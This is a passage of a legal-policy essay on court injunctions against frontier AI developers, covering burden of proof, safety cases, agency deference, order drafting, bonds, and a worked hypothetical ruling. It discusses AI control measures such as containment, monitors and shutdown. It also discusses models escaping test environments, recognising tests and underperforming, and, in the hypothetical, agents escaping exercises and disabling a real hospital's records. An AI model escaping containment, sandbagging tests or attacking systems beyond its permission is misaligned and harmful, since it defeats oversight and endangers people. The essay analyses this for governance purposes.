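American plaintiffs normally have to justify a preliminary injunction, however large the harm they allege, but a statute can relieve them of that burden. In *Gonzales v. O Centro Espírita Beneficente União do Vegetal* (2006), a small religious group wanted to keep drinking a hallucinogenic tea, and a federal statute required the government to justify interfering with its worship. The trial judge thought the evidence about the tea's health risks was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court held that each side has the same burdens before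 trial as at trial, so the evenly balanced evidence favored the worshippers. If a legislature made AI developers prove safety at trial, they would also have to prove it at the injunction hearing.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a worker hurt while operating a loader, California's highest court shifted the burden of proof without a statute. It held that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, partly because the manufacturer has most of the technical evidence. AI developers also hold most of the evidence about their models, but plaintiffs who fear a future extinction cannot first show an injury from it, because it has not happened.

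A judge can shift part of the burden without new law, because the duty to produce evidence is separate from the duty to persuade the court. She can order the company to produce its test results, and draw an unfavourable conclusion if it withholds them, while the plaintiffs still have to persuade her that the danger is real. This would not help the man in the tram case, because he offers no mechanism of harm that the city could answer. In the plague defence, the company would have to produce the evidence for its own claim. This partial shift seems preferable to a full one, because it addresses the plaintiffs' main disadvantage, their lack of access to the company's evidence, without requiring the judge to treat every unanswered question as proof of danger.

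### What proof of safety could mean

If a developer had to prove safety, it would most likely use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

For an AI model, the main claim might be that staff can use it inside the company for six months without a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the model can't escape its test environment, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that someone could shut it down in time. Each claim would need its own evidence, and outside reviewers would try to refute it. Johnson reports that the physicist Francesco Calogero suggested something similar for colliders, with one team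 assessing the danger objectively and another arguing that the experiment was dangerous.

Reviewers should look especially for assumptions that several arguments share. Suppose a developer offers three arguments, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. But if all three assume that the model can't recognise a test, and there is a 5 percent chance that it can, the chance that all three fail is at least 5 percent.

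OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it announced that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff and then to release. It also said frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Having introduced safety cases itself, OpenAI would struggle to argue before the Florida judge that they are impractical. But if outsiders can't examine these safety cases, they have the same weakness Johnson found in CERN's reports.

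A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years.

The main objection to requiring a safety case is that nobody can yet prove that a much stronger model is safe. If that is true, a developer who had to prove safety would always lose, and a plaintiff who had to prove danger might always lose too. The judge would then decide the motion by assigning the burden of proof, before anyone presented evidence.

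The objection is strong against a demand to prove that AI in general will never cause a catastrophe, but weaker against demands to prove narrower claims. Engineers can test whether a training system is connected to the internet, or whether its shutdown works in 35 seconds. They can't use such tests to show that a future model won't persuade an employee to help it. A judge could still ask for proof of containment before training and much more before release. If she demands proof that no developer could supply, she is in effect ordering a halt and should justify it as one.

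### Leaving the decision to legislatures and agencies

Many judges would prefer to leave a decision this large to someone else, and they have precedent for doing so. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that told nuclear licensing boards to assume that permanently stored waste would release no radiation into the environment. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

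There are good reasons to apply this to AI. A judge sees the companies being sued and the evidence the lawyers present. Legislators can bind the whole industry, hire technical staff, and change the rules as models change. The legislation Amodei outlined in November 2026 would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. An agency with those powers could examine a model before anyone sued and restrict one training run without stopping the company's other work.

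But no such agency exists yet. In *Baltimore Gas*, the justices deferred to a judgment that experts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had made. Without an agency, a judge who defers is deferring to the company's judgment about its own product. She can't postpone the question either, because the company will keep training models unless she orders it to stop. The chance that Congress might someday pass a law is no reason to dismiss the case, just as it would be no reason to dismiss a town's complaint about a cracking dam.

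Johnson also argued in 2016 that agency scientists tend to underrate the dangers of their own experiments, and that elections don't correct this because voters neglect unlikely disasters and politicians may have left office before one happens. He thought a generalist judge could recognise haste and self-interest without knowing the science. Johnson was writing about agencies that run experiments, so his argument applies less to an agency that regulates private companies. It would apply more if the government wanted a model for its own military projects and also had to decide whether the model was safe.

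He credited courts with the time and resources to explore a problem in depth. That may be true of a trial, but a judge with an urgent motion and a few weeks of evidence has neither. This is a reason to keep any order narrow and revise it as she learns more. If Congress creates the agency that Amodei describes, and its experts approve a training run after examining the evidence, a judge should rarely stop the run. Until then, refusing to rule on the danger would have the same effect as ruling for the company.

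## Writing the order, with a worked ruling

A judge who does rule on the danger can usually choose an option between a total halt and no injunction. She can let a company train a model but not release it, or allow both while an inspector watches.

### What a narrower order changes

In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture allowed farmers to plant alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller. The department had not prepared the environmental impact statement that NEPA requires. Growers of ordinary alfalfa, who feared that bees would carry the altered gene into their fields, sued and won. The trial judge cancelled the approval, banned almost all further planting until the agency finished the statement, and forbade it to approve even limited planting in the meantime. The government did not appeal the finding that it had broken the law, so only the remedy was in dispute at the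 Supreme Court, as the law firm Dorsey (2010) noted.

The Supreme Court reversed the order seven to one in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the growers could not show that a partial approval would harm them, since the agency might have allowed planting only far from their fields. The judge also had no reason to add an injunction, "a drastic and extraordinary remedy", if cancelling the approval was enough to protect the growers (quoted in JURIST, *Supreme Court strikes down injunction against genetically modified seed*, 2010).

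AI companies will cite this decision, but it concerned a permanent injunction in federal court, and the judge could cancel an agency's approval as a milder remedy. No agency licenses AI training, so the nearest milder remedy there is a narrower injunction. A judge in an AI case can still use Alito's method and ask what each restriction adds to the milder ones. A narrower order usually burdens the defendant much less and drives fewer customers and researchers to rivals. It may also rest on a stronger legal claim.

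Plaintiffs will answer that nobody can trust a company to obey a narrower order. In August 2010 a federal trial judge rejected a similar argument about engineered sugar beets, finding the plaintiffs' fear that growers would break the agency's conditions too speculative to justify an injunction (Faegre Drinker, 2010). The San Francisco plaintiffs have better evidence, because they allege that OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done, and a company can't reliably restrain agents it isn't watching.

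### Whom the order protects

In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the US Supreme Court held by six to three that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. An injunction may go only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that for a pregnant woman challenging the President's order on birthright citizenship, complete relief meant protecting her own child, not every child in the same position. Plaintiffs who want wider protection can try to bring a class action, according to Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025).

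This limit would hardly narrow an order against a threat to everyone. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the example of a neighbour who blasts music at night. A judge can protect the person who sued only by ordering the neighbour to turn it down, which also helps everyone else on the street. In the same way, no judge could save one plaintiff from extinction and leave everyone else in danger. The limit matters more for harms that a court can prevent for some people and not others. For example, a federal judge could protect the data of the plaintiffs' children without covering anyone else's.

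The decision doesn't bind the judges in San Francisco and Highlands County, because the Court was interpreting the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gives federal judges their power to grant injunctions, while state judges get theirs from state law. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), California's highest court held that a private plaintiff who has standing under the Unfair Competition Law may seek an injunction whose main purpose is to protect the general public. Florida's attorney general already sues on the public's behalf.

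### The terms an order must settle

Training, internal use and release pose different dangers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says the July hack of another company's platform began inside OpenAI. If so, a ban on releasing new models would not have stopped it. Such a ban would do more against misuse, such as by someone seeking help with a biological weapon.

If the order forbids "more capable" models, the judge has to say how to measure capability. A new model may be better at mathematics and worse at writing, and an old one improves when its developer gives it better tools or more time to work. The judge could set the limit by the computing power used in training, as California's legislature did in 2025 when it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An inspector can check the planned size of a training run before it starts. But developers keep getting more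 out of the same computing power, so a limit set in March may allow a much stronger model by December. Tests measure ability more directly, but they can only be run after at least some training. A model may also score below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested.

It seems best for the order to both limit computing power before training and require tests of dangerous skills before anyone uses the model. Suppose a company's best existing model completes 30 of 100 exercises in breaking into networks. The order could forbid internal use of any model that completes more than 35, which allows for some chance variation in scores. The company could still use a model that had improved only at translation.

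The judge can have the order expire after 90 days, rather than at trial, unless the plaintiffs return with evidence that the danger remains. By then she would also have the inspector's findings. Under Florida's rule, a company can also move to dissolve or change the order, and a judge must hear the motion within five days of the company's request for a hearing.

The order should also state what the company must do to resume. "Until the model is safe" is too vague. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training and deployment, but it sets no mandatory timeline or penalty, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A judge could order similar checks with deadlines, and the companies that signed the accord would have trouble calling those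 checks unworkable.

Someone has to check whether the company is obeying the order, and the Microsoft antitrust case offers a model. The final judgment of 2002 set up a committee of three software experts who worked full time at the company's expense and could read its source code. In an earlier dispute between the government and Microsoft, the trial judge asked a law professor to determine whether the company had broken a settlement, and a federal appeals court removed the professor. An inspector should therefore report what the company did, and the judge should decide whether it broke the order.

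Finally, a company outside the case may release a stronger model while the order is in force. The order would then probably prevent less harm and hurt the defendant more, so the judge could provide for a new hearing within two weeks of such a release. Lifting the order automatically would be a mistake, because a rival's release doesn't make the defendant's model any safer.

### Are the two requests clear enough?

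Judges can fine or jail people who disobey injunctions, so a defendant must be able to tell what the order forbids. Federal and Florida rules require the judge to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail without referring the reader to another document. She therefore can't just order OpenAI to follow the accord or its own safety policy. California judges ask whether an ordinary person would understand what the order prohibits.

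The woman who asked the San Francisco court in April to lock her former boyfriend's ChatGPT account could easily specify what she wanted, since everyone knew which account she meant. OpenAI had already offered to suspend it and to take some steps against new ones, according to her *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), so the application could concentrate on what the offer left out, such as warning other victims. Judges in the larger cases could likewise ask the companies which terms they would accept before drafting an order.

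The four nonprofits' main request is harder to turn into an order. EconoTimes reports that it sets the ceiling at the defendants' "most capable systems" on the day of the suit. The date is clear, but the ceiling is ambiguous. If it includes unreleased models, a company could release its strongest secret model the next day. If each company has its own ceiling, the order would also keep the weakest defendant behind its rivals. The request about research by AI systems is narrower, but the judge would have to define "autonomously" and decide, for example, whether an engineer who approves 1,000 experiments with one click is directing them.

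Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits also call unlawful. One is deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and a judge could write a workable order against that. Another is deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks. An order in those words would leave the parties to argue in a contempt hearing about whether the systems pose such risks, which they are already arguing about now.

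Florida's main request depends on the phrase "third-party approved safety guardrails", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). The phrase doesn't specify who the third party is, what it must approve or by what standard. OpenAI could hire a friendly consultant to approve a content filter, then claim it had complied. The order would also bind Altman, who could face contempt over the meaning of "guardrails".

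Among Florida's smaller requests, a ban on using the first person is unusually clear, though it may raise First Amendment problems. The request to ban prolonging conversations is vague, because a useful answer can also lead to another question. I doubt that either suit's central request is specific enough as it stands, but both sets of plaintiffs could fix this by naming an activity, a measure and an inspector.

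### The injunction bond

A federal judge sets the plaintiff's bond at the amount she considers proper to protect the defendant against a mistaken injunction. The United States and its agencies do not have to post one. In a 1985 case about development around Lake Tahoe, the Ninth Circuit said judges may require only a nominal bond, or none, when full security would keep a plaintiff from getting judicial review.

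California is stricter with private plaintiffs. The judge must require a bond, though a statute exempts public bodies and the judge may excuse a plaintiff who is too poor to get one. In *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991), a trade-secrets case, the state's Court of Appeal rejected a $1,000 bond as too small because the judge should have considered the defendants' likely lost profits and legal fees. In Florida, a judge may require a bond from the state or waive it after considering the public interest. A private plaintiff there needs no bond for an order issued solely to prevent physical injury, but could lose that exception by adding a request about children's data.

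A bond large enough to cover a halted frontier developer's losses would defeat almost any private suit. ChatGPT earns about $2 billion a month, according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). If going without new models cost OpenAI a quarter of that revenue for a year, the bond would be $6 billion. At 1 percent, a bonding company would charge $60 million a year, and it would probably require collateral as well. It is unclear whether California's exception for poor plaintiffs would cover a solvent charity just because the bond is so large.

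Bonds discourage reckless requests, and a defendant that loses billions to a mistaken order can fairly complain. In federal court, a wrongly enjoined defendant generally can't recover damages without a bond, as the Supreme Court noted in *W. R. Grace v. Local Union 759* (1983). But requiring a bond that covers all the defendant's potential losses makes a company harder to stop the more it earns, however strong the case against it.

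The judge can ease this problem by narrowing the order, which reduces the losses a bond has to cover. She should also keep the bond consistent with the balance of hardships. If the plaintiff posts full security, the company can recover its financial losses, so the judge should mostly leave them out of the comparison of irreparable harms. Otherwise she would count the same losses against the plaintiff twice. If she waives the bond, she should count the company's financial losses in full.

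### A worked ruling

Calder is a hypothetical developer about to train a new model, Calder 5. Last year it ran 40 security exercises in which agents built on its current model, Calder 4, attacked a simulated hospital. In two of them, the agents escaped and attacked a real county hospital that used the same scheduling software. The second time, they took its medication records offline for nine hours, but no patient died. The hospital asks a judge to stop Calder from training or releasing stronger models until trial, which is a year away. It says Calder 5 could end humanity, and it counts the loss of all future generations as part of that harm.

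The judge considers three possible orders:

- Containment would keep Calder's test agents off the internet and let an inspector check. It would cost $20 million.
- A release hold would let Calder train the model under containment but not release it before outside testers had examined it. It would cost a further $5 billion, including what the public would lose by waiting.
- A training halt is what the hospital wants. It would cost $40 billion.

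She gives the hospital a 70 percent chance of winning on the break-ins, because Calder's agents entered its computers without permission. She gives it a 20 percent chance on new models, because courts seldom stop a nuisance that doesn't exist yet. That doubt is about the law, not about how dangerous Calder 5 is, so she won't count the same doubt twice when she weighs the harm.

The experts agree that to cause a catastrophe, Calder 5 would have to escape, be able to kill everyone, and do so before anyone stopped it. The hospital's expert puts these chances at 20, 10 and 10 percent, which multiply to one in 500 for the year. Calder's expert puts each at 1 percent, which gives one in a million. But Calder's logs show two escapes in 40 exercises, or 5 percent. If the judge uses that figure for escape and accepts Calder's other two, the chance is one in 200,000. Even this may be too low, because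 Calder 5 will be stronger than Calder 4, and a model that can escape is probably harder to stop.

She then estimates how much each order would reduce risk in the interim, leaving out any risk that would only return later. Containment would remove half of the year's risk, and the release hold another tenth. A halt would remove all of Calder's own risk, but rivals would take up 70 percent of the work, with similar dangers, so the net reduction would be 30 percent. The halt, which the hospital prefers, would cost eight times as much as containment and the release hold together and remove half as much risk.

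Under strict *Winter*, the judge grants only the containment order. Calder plans 60 more exercises before trial, and if each has a 5 percent chance of failing, there is a 95 percent chance of another escape. Both earlier escapes reached this hospital, so more harm there is likely, and losing medication records could injure patients in ways that money can't repair. The balance of equities and the public interest also favor protecting patients at a cost of $20 million. She refuses the other two orders because neither extinction nor success on the claim about new models is likely. If Calder's agents had never escaped, she would have refused all three orders, even if both experts had agreed on a risk of one in 500.

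Under a sliding scale like California's, with the loss capped at the deaths of everyone now alive, she also grants containment, which is worth its cost if it prevents even one death. For the release hold she uses the one-in-200,000 estimate. Removing a tenth of that risk prevents about 4,100 expected deaths, worth $56 billion at the official value. The hospital's side is 20 percent of that, or about $11 billion, and the other side is 80 percent of $5 billion, or $4 billion, so she grants the hold. On Calder's one-in-a-million figure, the hospital's side would have been about $2 billion and she would have refused the hold, so this part of the ruling depends on the escape logs.

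She refuses the training halt because rivals would take up much of Calder's work. If they took up only 20 percent, a halt would remove 80 percent of the risk, 20 percentage points more than containment and the hold. The halt's extra $35 billion cost would then be justified if the year's risk was above about one in 160,000. At one in 200,000, she would still narrowly refuse.

Suppose a statute imposes burden shifting on AI developers. The escapes and the experts' causal account make the threat credible, so Calder has to prove safety. It can't show that its containment works, so the judge halts training and release. She lets training resume once Calder completes 300 exercises in a row without an escape, but requires separate proof for release. Completing the 300 exercises would show with 95 percent confidence that the escape rate is below 1 percent, and would take 12 weeks at 25 exercises a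 week.

| Standard | Containment | Release hold | Training halt | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict *Winter* | Grant | Refuse | Refuse | Whether harm and success are each likely |
| Sliding scale with capped harms | Grant | Grant | Refuse | The escape rate for the hold, rivals for the halt |
| Burden shifting | Grant | Grant | Grant until Calder proves containment | What Calder can prove |

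Under burden shifting, the judge never chooses between the estimates of one in 500 and one in a million. She also might not ask what rivals would do during the 12 weeks. If she did, she could refuse the halt as disproportionate. The sliding scale uses the evidence here best, but it requires her to defend more numbers.

In California, the county hospital does not have to post a bond. A private hospital might be able to post a $20 million bond for containment but could hardly post $5 billion for the release hold, so it could win the hold and be unable to use it.

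### Signs that a ruling has gone wrong

A lawyer reading such a ruling can start by looking for the judge's estimate of how much the order would reduce the chance of disaster. A judge who cites a 25 percent chance of disaster, but never estimates the chance with the order in force, has treated the total risk as if the order would remove all of it. In the Calder case, a judge who made this mistake would have credited the training halt with more than three times its real benefit, and might have preferred it to the less burdensome orders.

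Another bad sign is concluding that the plaintiff has shown enough because extinction would be terrible. Rereading the opinion as if the feared harm were 1,000 deaths can reveal this mistake. The reasons for believing that the machine could cause the harm should look just as strong. If they now look thin, the judge was relying on the size of the harm in place of proof.

Judges can make the opposite mistake by calling a danger remote or speculative to avoid looking at the evidence. The Ninth Circuit did this in its few sentences on Wagner's fears, although the case failed for other reasons too. If an opinion would read the same had the plaintiffs brought ten times as much evidence, the judge probably didn't weigh what they brought. In the Calder case, a judge who dismissed a one-in-a-million chance as too small to consider might never have opened the logs that showed a 5 percent escape rate.

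The terms should also match the findings. A judge who bans all new models after finding only that agents broke into computers hasn't given reasons for most of her order. If she finds that a company can't contain its agents, ordering only a monthly report leaves the danger in place.
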